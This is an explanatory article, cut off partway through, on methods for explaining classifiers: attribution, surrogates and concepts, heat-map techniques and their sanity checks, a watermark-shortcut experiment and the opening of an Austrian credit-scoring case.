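# Three ways to explain a classifier: tracing inputs, approximating decisions and re-expressing them in human concepts

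## What it means to explain a classifier, and three ways to do it

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or an X-ray "fracture" or "no fracture". Engineers usually build one by gathering examples that people have already labelled and running a learning algorithm, which adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting function may be very accurate, but with millions of adjusted numbers it is almost impossible for a person to read. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people a usable account of what such a function does. In this crowded field, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) counts 362 publications that propose a way to measure how good an explanation is.

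A classifier's features are the parts of an input that it receives, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a message or an applicant's income. Most classifiers compute a score from the features, then use the score to make a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an introductory course, shows the difference with a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder. With the threshold at 0.95, only the first does. The emails and the learned function are the same in both cases. Only the threshold differs, and somebody chose it, perhaps because losing a real message is worse than letting an advert through. So "why is this spam?" can mean "why is the score so high?" or "why is the score above the threshold?", and an explanation may answer one question but not the other.

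People have tried many forms of explanation, including similar past cases and generated English sentences. Feature attribution, surrogate models and concept-based explanations differ in what they return.

Feature attribution assigns each feature a number for its contribution to a single decision. A negative number means the feature counted against the outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats this as a much narrower problem than explanation in general, and warns against reading the numbers as causal effects without further assumptions about where the data came from.

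A surrogate model is a function, such as a short decision tree, a few if-then rules or a simple formula, fitted to the classifier's outputs, so a user can give it a new input and get a prediction. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, distinguish surrogate models from attributions on this basis, since a list of attributions alone gives no way to get from an input to an output.

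A concept-based explanation is stated in terms of concepts, which are properties people can name or recognise, such as "striped". A concept need not be a single feature. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe the state of a neural network as a point in a space whose axes are things like pixel values and the activity of artificial neurons. They describe people as thinking in a different space, with axes like "curly". On this view, interpreting the network means finding a mapping from its space to the human one, though they concede that the mapping will be imperfect and will never cover every human concept.

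Concept-based explanations differ from the other two types in their vocabulary, as *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) shows. A method can assign a number to the concept "striped" just as it can to a pixel. The result is an attribution over concepts, so the three types overlap more than their names suggest.

### One spam filter, explained three ways

Take a spam filter small enough to know completely. It has two yes-or-no features. Let m = 1 if the message contains the word "money", and u = 1 if the sender is unknown to the recipient; otherwise each is 0. The score is

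score = 0.1 + 0.2m + 0.1u + 0.5mu

and 0.5 or more counts as spam. The term 0.5mu vanishes unless both features are present.

| Message | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0.1 | not spam |
| "money", known sender | 0.3 | not spam |
| no "money", unknown sender | 0.2 | not spam |
| "money", unknown sender | 0.9 | spam |

Suppose a message contains the word "money", comes from an unknown sender, scores 0.9 and lands in the spam folder. The simplest attribution method removes one feature at a time and recomputes the score. Without "money", the score falls by 0.7 to 0.2. With "money" restored but a known sender, it falls by 0.6 to 0.3. The explanation therefore assigns 0.7 to "money" and 0.6 to the unknown sender. Both numbers are correct, and they are useful because either change alone would have kept the message out of the spam folder.

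But these attributions add up to 1.3, while the difference between this message's score, 0.9, and the score of a message with neither feature, 0.1, is only 0.8. The message with neither feature is the baseline, the reference input against which an attribution measures the decision. Attributions that add up to the difference between the two scores satisfy completeness, and these do not. The excess is 0.5 because removing either feature eliminates the joint term, so the procedure counts that whole term twice, once for "money" and once for the unknown sender.

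Removing features one at a time can also account for too little of a score. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, invents an equally transparent scorer of film reviews. It gives 0.9 to any review containing "very good"; failing that, 0.7 for "nice"; failing that, 0.6 for "good"; and otherwise 0. A review with both "good" and "nice" scores 0.7. Removing "nice" lowers the score to 0.6, and removing "good" leaves it unchanged. Single removals therefore explain only 0.1 of the 0.7, because the remaining word still produces most or all of the score. Camburu compares two more careful approaches. Looking for the smallest set of words sufficient for the same score selects "nice" alone. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, give 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good". Camburu regards both explanations as correct. An attribution therefore always involves a choice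 about how to treat features that act together, even when the model's formula is known.

For the spam filter, a surrogate is easy to find: "spam if the message contains 'money' and the sender is unknown". It agrees with the filter on all four possible decisions, so its fidelity, the measured agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the classifier's, is 100%. But it does not reproduce the scores. It gives the same output for a message at 0.3 as for one at 0.1, so it can't show which legitimate messages came closest to being marked as spam. The rule also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, a friend's email about money becomes spam, and the accurate rule is just "spam if it contains 'money'". The removal numbers stay at 0.7 and 0.6 because they concern the score.

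Finally, the filter can be described as catching "an unsolicited request for money". This restates the rule as a concept, and for most people it is the best of the three explanations because it is short and connects with what they already know about spam. But it goes further than the formula supports. A stranger's email saying "please wire me some cash" is an unsolicited request for money, yet it scores only 0.2. An email scores 0.9 if it comes from a hotel the recipient has never dealt with and says that somebody left a money clip at the desk. The concept fits the filter only to the extent that the two features coincide with it in real mail, which needs to be checked.

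### Local or global, added afterwards or built in

The figure of 0.7 for "money" applies to only one message. In an email from a known sender, removing the same word lowers the score by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1. An explanation of a single decision is called local, and an explanation of the classifier's behaviour over all inputs is called global. The rule "spam if both" is global, and with two yes-or-no features it is both accurate and simple. With thousands of features, a global explanation usually loses accuracy or simplicity, which is why so much work offers only local explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature can matter near one input but not overall, or the reverse.

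Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) are warier. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, they compare most of the field's output to scientific models such as Newtonian mechanics, which work well within a domain, are wrong outside it, and mislead anyone who hasn't learned where the domain ends. An expert who knows the limits of a local approximation can use it to answer "what if" questions, but a refused applicant who receives it as "the explanation" usually doesn't know it has limits. They also object to giving each feature a single weight. If someone believes a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings, it is unclear whether the belief depends on the legs, on the wings, or weakly on both. The same problem arises with the term 0.5mu.

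Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post hoc explanation is computed for a classifier that has already been trained, while a built-in explanation is part of the classifier's design. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, nearly has a built-in explanation. It tests an email against a set of rules, adds up the points for the rules that apply and compares the total with a threshold. The default threshold is 5.0, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*. A sample report in Apache's *Why do the message score and the number of stars show something different?* itemises the points for a message that scored 8.6, including 1.7 for an irregular message ID, 1.0 for images with little text and 0.6 for signs of a forged Outlook message. Apart from rounding, the items sum to the total because the program calculates the total by adding them.

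The largest item, however, is 5.0 points for a "Bayesian spam probability" of 99 to 100%, which is enough on its own to reach the default threshold. That probability is the output of a learned classifier, so although the list of points is accurate, more than half of the total score comes from another black box.

An explanation can look the same whether it is post hoc or built in. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for sorting explanation methods, makes this point about rules. If a mail program sorted messages by the rule "spam if both", the rule would be the classifier itself, so it would be a built-in explanation. If the same rule were fitted afterwards to the scoring formula, it would be a post hoc surrogate and could be wrong about the formula's decisions.

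Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from this risk that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, rather than black boxes explained afterward. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it would equal that model and nobody would need the black box. The toy rule is a partial exception, since it reproduces every decision but not the scores, but such exceptions become rarer as classifiers grow. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are a table of meaningful features.

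### Convincing is not the same as faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and they think the habit of confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and gives the judge reasons. If the reasons are persuasive but unrelated to how the program reached its prediction, the judge is arguably worse off than with no reasons.

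An explanation can help people use a classifier and still be a false account of its reasoning, so helpfulness is not enough to test whether an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights don't show how the classifier reached its decisions.

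People also cannot judge faithfulness by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the classifier well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues describe how this problem arises in practice. Suppose a heat map, which lights up the supposedly important pixels in an image, highlights the background instead of the animal. The method that drew the map may have failed, or the map may be accurate and the classifier may really depend on the background. The map would look the same in both cases. Cases where somebody knows from another source what the classifier relies on therefore deserve special attention.

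High fidelity does not show that an explanation is faithful either, although many papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms. Rudin objects that an explanation model can agree with a black box almost everywhere while using different features. Suppose the toy filter runs on an inbox where known senders always greet the recipient by name and strangers never do. The rule "spam if it contains 'money' and has no greeting by name" then matches every decision the filter makes on that mail, even though the greeting is not among the filter's inputs. Measurements on that mail could not reveal the difference, which would appear only when a spammer wrote "Dear Alice".

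Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a method called "inherently interpretable" still needs evidence that its built-in explanations are faithful. Their example is attention, a mechanism that gives some words in a text more weight than others. Researchers had taken these weights as an explanation of a network's output until several studies cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample, since any explanation simpler than the classifier loses information and counterexamples will always turn up. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and on which inputs. That seems right, though it leaves open how much unfaithfulness a judge or a doctor should accept.

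### Which question do the algorithms answer?

If faithfulness comes in degrees, it helps to know what question an explanation was meant to answer. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who finds an email in the spam folder and has seven questions about it. They then examine which of these questions existing explanation algorithms can answer.

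What distinguishes spam from normal email in general is a question about the world, whereas explanation algorithms describe models. If people disagree about what spam is, they can't use a model to settle the disagreement.

We can ask why a spam filter classified a particular message as spam, or how the filter works in general. Renftle and colleagues take both as questions about how the filter came to be. A full answer would cover the training data, the type of function the engineers chose and the procedure that fitted it. Attribution methods need none of this information because they run on the finished model.

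We can ask whether the filter works like the one Alice used before, and why it disagrees with her about this message. For complex models the answers are trivial, because two models with millions of parameters almost never compute the same function, and neither can be expected to compute Alice's.

One way to find out what distinguishes the emails labelled spam in the training data from the rest is to train several simple models on that data, which people did long before explainable AI existed. Another is to extract simple functions from a complex filter, which amounts to answering the last question on the list, how the filter distinguishes spam from non-spam.

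The remaining question, in its general form, is how to represent a model as a simple function of interpreted attributes. An interpreted attribute is one that people can understand and talk about, such as the sender's domain, a word or the length of the message. A technical attribute exists only for the computation. An example is the first principal component of an email's numerical encoding, a single number that summarises hundreds of others and usually has no name. The distinction depends on the audience. An IP address is an interpreted attribute for someone who runs a mail server but a technical one for most of the people whose mail passes through it, and the same is true of many entries in a SpamAssassin report.

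The weakest step in this argument is the dismissal of Alice's most natural question, why this message went to spam. Elsewhere in the paper, Renftle and colleagues allow that one could answer it by finding a small change to the message that reverses the decision. On that reading, "delete the word 'money' and the score falls by 0.7" is a good reply. Their argument is firmer about what methods of this sort can't do. None will tell Alice whether the message really is spam, or why training produced this filter and not another. They add that nobody has shown how answering the remaining question would produce trust or fairness.

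The question leaves two tasks, approximation and translation. Approximation means replacing a complex function with a simpler one. Simpler replacements tend to be less faithful, and there is no agreed measure of simplicity to help balance the two. Translation means going from technical attributes to interpreted ones, and its difficulty varies widely. If a filter's only input is a single bit that is 1 exactly when the email contains "money", translation is trivial. If the filter relies on a principal component that happens to track the word "money", a translation exists but somebody has to discover it. If the component tracks nothing that people have a word for, no translation exists. The toy filter's features are already in plain English, so it needs almost no translation and makes explanation look easier than it often is.

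Images usually require both tasks. A function of raw pixel values that closely matches an image classifier will be nearly as complicated as the classifier itself. Renftle and colleagues propose translating into shapes and objects first and approximating afterwards, but in 2024 they called this combination an open challenge. Ribeiro and colleagues had already described a related limitation. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an explanation that can only point to patches of the image can't express why, because the tone covers the whole image.

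Renftle and colleagues treat feature attribution as a kind of approximation, rather than as a third category alongside surrogates and translation into concepts. Their examples of local approximation are LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and integrated gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature on the way from a baseline to the input. Many researchers would call all three attribution methods. They explain in a note that their definition of "surrogate model" deliberately includes feature attribution and that usage elsewhere may differ.

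The broad usage comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), who proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that any explanation of a prediction be viewed as a model in its own right. In the class of methods they study, the list of numbers supplies the coefficients of a linear function, which starts from a constant and adds each feature's number if that feature is present. Dembinsky and colleagues keep attribution and surrogates as separate categories but say that the two overlap. Their example is LIME, which fits a surrogate and gives the user attribution scores.

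The toy filter suggests that the broad usage goes a little too far. If its removal numbers are read as a function, 0.1 + 0.7m + 0.6u, the message that scored 0.9 gets 1.4, and a friend's email about money gets 0.8, well over the threshold, although the filter gives it 0.3. The function is a very poor surrogate for the filter, but 0.7 and 0.6 are exactly how much the first message's score would drop if each feature were removed on its own. So some attributions approximate the classifier and others are measurements at a single point, and the numbers alone don't show which.

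## A horse recognised by a copyright tag: tracing a decision back to pixels

For an image classifier, researchers usually draw the attribution as a heat map (also called a saliency map or relevance map), with one number per pixel shown as a colour.

One prominent success of such maps involved classifiers that recognise horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small-scale patterns in each region of a picture and takes a weighted sum of the summaries. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The network was better overall, but the two were nearly equal on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks real horses above everything else,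 was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, but on some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where a line of small print named the source of the photograph. When the researchers went through the collection, they found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The collection had been in use for almost a decade without anyone noticing them.

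When they then erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it found a horse there. Erasing the tag barely changed the network's score. The "Clever Hans" of the paper's title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioner's face and couldn't answer without seeing it.

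The tag accounts for only some of the decisions, since most horse pictures don't have one. To explain the rest, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a map for every horse picture and used a program to group similar maps. This produced four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The same procedure exposed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when inspecting its maps by hand. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels, and a strip of plain blue padding had become evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output.

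In both cases the map gave reason for a suspicion, and editing the input confirmed it. How much the map contributed to that suspicion depends on the method used to compute it.

### Four ways to compute a heat map

The simplest map is the gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel's value changes slightly. In the toy spam filter, if "money" and "unknown sender" could vary smoothly between 0 and 1, the gradients for the message that scored 0.9 would be 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Removing each feature gave the same numbers because the formula is a straight line in each feature taken alone. A neural network's score is not a straight line in each input, so its gradients usually differ from the effects of removing features.

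A gradient describes what would change the score, which isn't quite the same as what produced it. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, a network that plays the video game Breakout had its strongest gradients around the ball and weaker ones on the ball itself, because moving the ball to one of those nearby positions would have changed the network's scores most.

Gradients can also miss a feature entirely. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x could have raised the output.

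A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, each product is exactly the amount that feature added to the score. This variant doesn't help at x = 2, where the product is still zero. The product is also zero for any pixel whose value is zero, which means black in the usual encoding, no matter how much the classifier depends on that pixel being black.

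Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the class score and divides it up backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. The share is called relevance, and the rule for dividing it is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is the contribution to neuron j from neuron i in the layer below, usually i's value times the weight of the connection. The rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

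Consider an image with two pixels, a = 1 on a tag and b = 2 on a horse, and a network with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(3a + 0.5b) = 3 + 1 = 4

h₂ = ReLU(−a + 2b) = −1 + 4 = 3

score = h₁ + 2h₂ = 4 + 6 = 10

In the backward pass, h₁ gets relevance 4 and h₂ gets 6. The tag pixel supplied 3 of the 4 units in h₁, so it receives 3 and the horse pixel receives 1. In h₂ the tag contributed −1 and the horse 4, for a total of 3, so the tag receives −1/3 of 6, which is −2, and the horse receives 4/3 of 6, which is 8. Altogether the tag has 1 and the horse has 9, which add up to the score of 10.

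Gradient times input gives the same answer here. The gradients are 1 and 4.5, and multiplying them by the pixel values gives 1 and 9. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two methods agree on any ReLU network without constant terms, provided LRP uses the epsilon rule, which adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero.

LRP's alpha-beta rules instead treat positive and negative contributions separately, and the simplest of them ignores the negative ones. In the example, all 6 of h₂'s units then go to the horse, and the final shares are 3 for the tag and 7 for the horse. The tag's share has tripled, although the network and the picture are the same. In the horse study, the network's maps came from an alpha-beta rule, while the Fisher vector maps came from the epsilon rule and a "flat" rule that spreads relevance evenly over the patch of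 image behind each local pattern. Some of the contrast between the two sets of maps may therefore come from the rules.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for a related reason. They describe two networks that return the same output for every possible input:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. LRP splits that output between the inputs in the ratio 3 to −1 in the first network, giving 1.5 and −0.5, and 2 to −1 in the second, giving 2 and −1. That difference doesn't help someone who wants to know how the decision depends on the inputs.

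Their alternative, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, which for images is usually solid black. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual picture, brightening every pixel in step, and averages the gradient along the way. For feature i,

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the class score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In practice a program takes 20 to 300 steps along the line and averages the gradients it finds. For the flat function above, with baseline 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and x gets the full 1. For the spam message, with a baseline of neither feature, "money" gets 0.45 and the unknown sender 0.35. These add up to 0.8, the whole difference from the baseline score, so the method satisfies completeness. It also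 gives identical results for f and g, because gradients depend only on the function and not on how somebody wired it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, and they acknowledge that either a black image or random noise would qualify. The choice matters because each pixel's attribution is multiplied by (x_i − x′_i), so with a black baseline, a tag in black print gets no attribution, even if the classifier depends entirely on it. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of requirements.

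### Does the map change when the classifier does?

Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to mathematical requirements because they saw no way to tell by experiment whether a strange map came from a flaw in the classifier or in the method. A year later, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a minimum test that avoids this problem. If a map depends on what a network learned, it should change when someone erases that learning.

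They did this in two ways. First, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers, starting at the output end and working down in 17 stages. They recomputed the maps after each stage. Second, they trained smaller networks on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks can memorise more than 95% of their training examples but do no better than guessing on new pictures, so their maps should not resemble those of a properly trained network.

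Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its unusually crisp pictures barely changed when every weight in the network was randomised. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier.

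Even with much of the network randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the maps produced by integrated gradients and gradient times input. The signs of the maps' values, however, were scrambled. The correlation between the old and new maps dropped to zero almost at once when signs were counted, but stayed high when they were ignored. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by the input, since random gradients multiplied by a picture of a bird still look like a bird.

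Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, doubted that the test had been fair to guided backpropagation. A handwritten digit is alone in its picture, so a random network and a trained one might both reasonably produce a map of the digit. They designed tasks where the right map for a trained network would differ from that for an untrained one. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. Maps for untrained networks highlighted both halves, while maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, both with guided backpropagation and with the plain gradient.

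That answers the criticism that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether, but it makes the test less useful, because whether a method passes now depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that, done carefully, the test may be too weak to separate methods. Passing it proves little, since a method that used a network's weights to generate a random pattern of dots would pass easily. Yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a new image classifier that produces its own maps, reports that the maps change when the weights are randomised and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

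### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Neither test reproduces the situation in the horse story, where someone sees a tag highlighted and has to decide whether the classifier depends on it. Reproducing it requires giving the same pictures to classifiers that learned to use a tag and to others for which the tag was not useful in training. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of classifier in *Feature salience*.

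They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and some text. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried the watermark, so it was a useful shortcut for telling them apart. In a second, half of the dogs and half of the cats carried it, so it was no use on its own. In a third, none of the pictures had a watermark. For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, one for each combination of five data splits and five random starting points.

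The shortcut worked as intended. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
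| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The classifiers in the first row relied on the watermark and got much worse when it stopped predicting the animal. Those in the second row did equally well whether or not the watermark predicted the animal. A heat map that helps people find shortcuts should distinguish these two groups.

Clark and colleagues applied five methods: integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) and deconvolution (an early backward-pass method similar to guided backpropagation). They ran each on the same test pictures with and without the watermark. Ignoring signs, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture, so a score of 2 means twice the average. These are the results for cats.

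| Method | Watermark was a shortcut | Watermark was uninformative | Watermark absent in training | Shortcut classifier, unmarked picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |

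An edge detector applied to the marked pictures gives 1.79 without using a classifier. The highest values come from classifiers trained only on pictures without watermarks.

Across all the classifiers, the presence of a watermark in the picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training explained 2% or 3%. Chance would almost never produce this second effect, and it went in the right direction for every method. But someone with a single map couldn't use it to tell whether the watermark had been a shortcut, because they would see a value of roughly 1.9 in either case.

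In the version of the experiment shown in the last column, the watermark always appeared in the same place, so a blank patch there was evidence for "cat", just as a watermark was evidence for "dog". Maps driven by information should give that patch extra weight even when it is blank, but the maps tested gave it roughly average weight.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the picture. To find out which kind of salience, they retrained all the classifiers with the colour scale inverted, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information and the classifiers did just as well. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same patch without it. Integrated gradients did too, except for the classifiers trained without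 watermarks. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta version of LRP still gave the watermark more importance.

The formula partly explains this. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline, which is usually zero. A pale watermark is far from zero in the normal encoding but close to it in the inverted one, where zero means white, so the multiplier shrinks. Some of the dependence on brightness therefore comes from the method's definition, and a different classifier wouldn't remove it. Integrated gradients meets all the mathematical requirements its inventors set, but none of them rules this out.

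A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with half of the animal pictures darkened and half of the vehicle pictures lightened so that overall lightness became a shortcut. The AUROC of classifiers trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer linked to the class. Four of the five methods still based the importance of lightness on how bright the test picture was, whatever the classifier had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, correctly gave lightness more weight in altered pictures only when lightness had been a shortcut.

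These results may not generalise, because Clark and colleagues tested only one small type of network, with default settings for nearly everything. They also didn't test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods that passed in 2018. More seriously, they ignored the signs of the attributions, which were what changed with the network in the 2018 experiments. A watermark that a classifier uses as evidence of "dog" should consistently count towards "dog", whereas one it has learned to disregard might not, so signed maps might separate the two groups better. But many published heat maps show only absolute values, and the result applies directly to people reading those.

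### A feature can matter and say nothing about the label

If a classifier trained on the half-and-half data did give weight to the watermark, neither the classifier nor the map would necessarily be at fault. A translucent watermark changes the pixels underneath it, and a good classifier might need to detect the watermark to correct for that change. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label, but it helps remove noise from a feature that is associated with the label.

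A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Each picture shows either a dog, with brightness 1, or a cat, with brightness 0. Pixel A records the animal's brightness plus any glare from the lamp, while pixel B, in an empty corner, records only the glare. The glare is 1 in half of the pictures of each animal and 0 in the rest.

| | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with glare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
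| Dog without glare | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat with glare | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat without glare | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B alone cannot distinguish dogs from cats, because it is 1 for half the dogs and half the cats. A alone gets 75% of the pictures right, since A = 1 could mean either animal. The score A − B gets all of them right. Its gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so a map that ignores signs gives an empty corner the same weight as the animal. A developer who sees that map, suspects a shortcut and blanks out the corner will reduce the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 75%.

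B is important in the sense that the classifier responds to it, since the score changes when B changes. The map is therefore right to include B, and a map that left it out would be a less faithful account of what the classifier computes. If "important" means informative about the label, B is not important by itself, although it determines the label once A is known to be 1.

Clark and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is associated with the label. They object that common tests of faithfulness reward methods for highlighting suppressors such as B, because the tests delete the top-ranked features and measure how far performance falls, and it falls a long way without B. Their requirement makes sense for someone hunting shortcuts, but it is too strict as a general definition, because the gradient, LRP and integrated gradients use only a classifier and one input,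 neither of which contains the labels of other pictures. Anyone with the labelled pictures can check whether B goes with dogs by comparing B in dogs and cats. An attribution can fairly be read as showing that the classifier uses B, but it doesn't measure whether B is associated with the label, which is what people usually want to know when they look for shortcuts.

The retest also casts doubt on the first reading, though less decisively. The AUROC of the classifiers trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one, so they responded to it, and some of the importance in their maps may be accurate. The classifiers trained on the half-and-half data performed the same with and without watermarks, yet integrated gradients still gave the mark 1.72 times the average. The classifiers may have been correcting for the mark, or the map may only have picked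 up a bright shape. AUROC can't distinguish these possibilities because it describes a whole test set. A direct check would compare each map with the change in that picture's score when the watermark is added.

### What happens to the horse

The 2019 study's central claim, that the Fisher vector classifier used the copyright tag, still holds. Erasing the tag made the classifier stop predicting "horse", and pasting it onto an image of a car made it predict "horse". These edits would be equally convincing without a heat map.

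The map seems to be weaker evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. In the 2026 experiments, maps highlighted features like white text in the corner of a photograph whether or not they affected the classifier's decision. The researchers also found in 2019 that the bright spot vanished from the map when they erased the tag, but this adds little, since an edge detector's bright spot would vanish too. If the tag had been equally common on every kind of picture, a similar map might have led someone to report a shortcut that didn't exist.

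The original study's neural network results are harder to explain by salience, however. The network was given the same tagged photographs, but its maps highlighted the horse and rider. If the maps followed whatever stood out, the tag should have appeared in both classifiers' maps. The difference could come from the different LRP rules or from the network itself, which had first been trained on a much larger collection of photographs and was far bigger than the networks Clark and colleagues used. Nobody has repeated their experiment on a Fisher vector classifier, so the question remains open.

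The other detail is the aeroplane padding, which was mostly a strip of uniform blue with no edges to detect. People inspecting the maps by eye had overlooked it, and it turned up only when a program compared the maps of many aeroplane pictures. Brightness could still have played some part, but the maps led to a shortcut that didn't stand out, and changing the padding confirmed it.

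## A refused phone contract: dividing a credit score among its inputs

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit check had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency that ran the check, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave her an explanation that contradicted the decision. It sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

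CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The agency pleaded trade secrecy, lost in court in 2019, and still told her nothing more. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, she sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get her data, the formula, the value the formula assigned to each item, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

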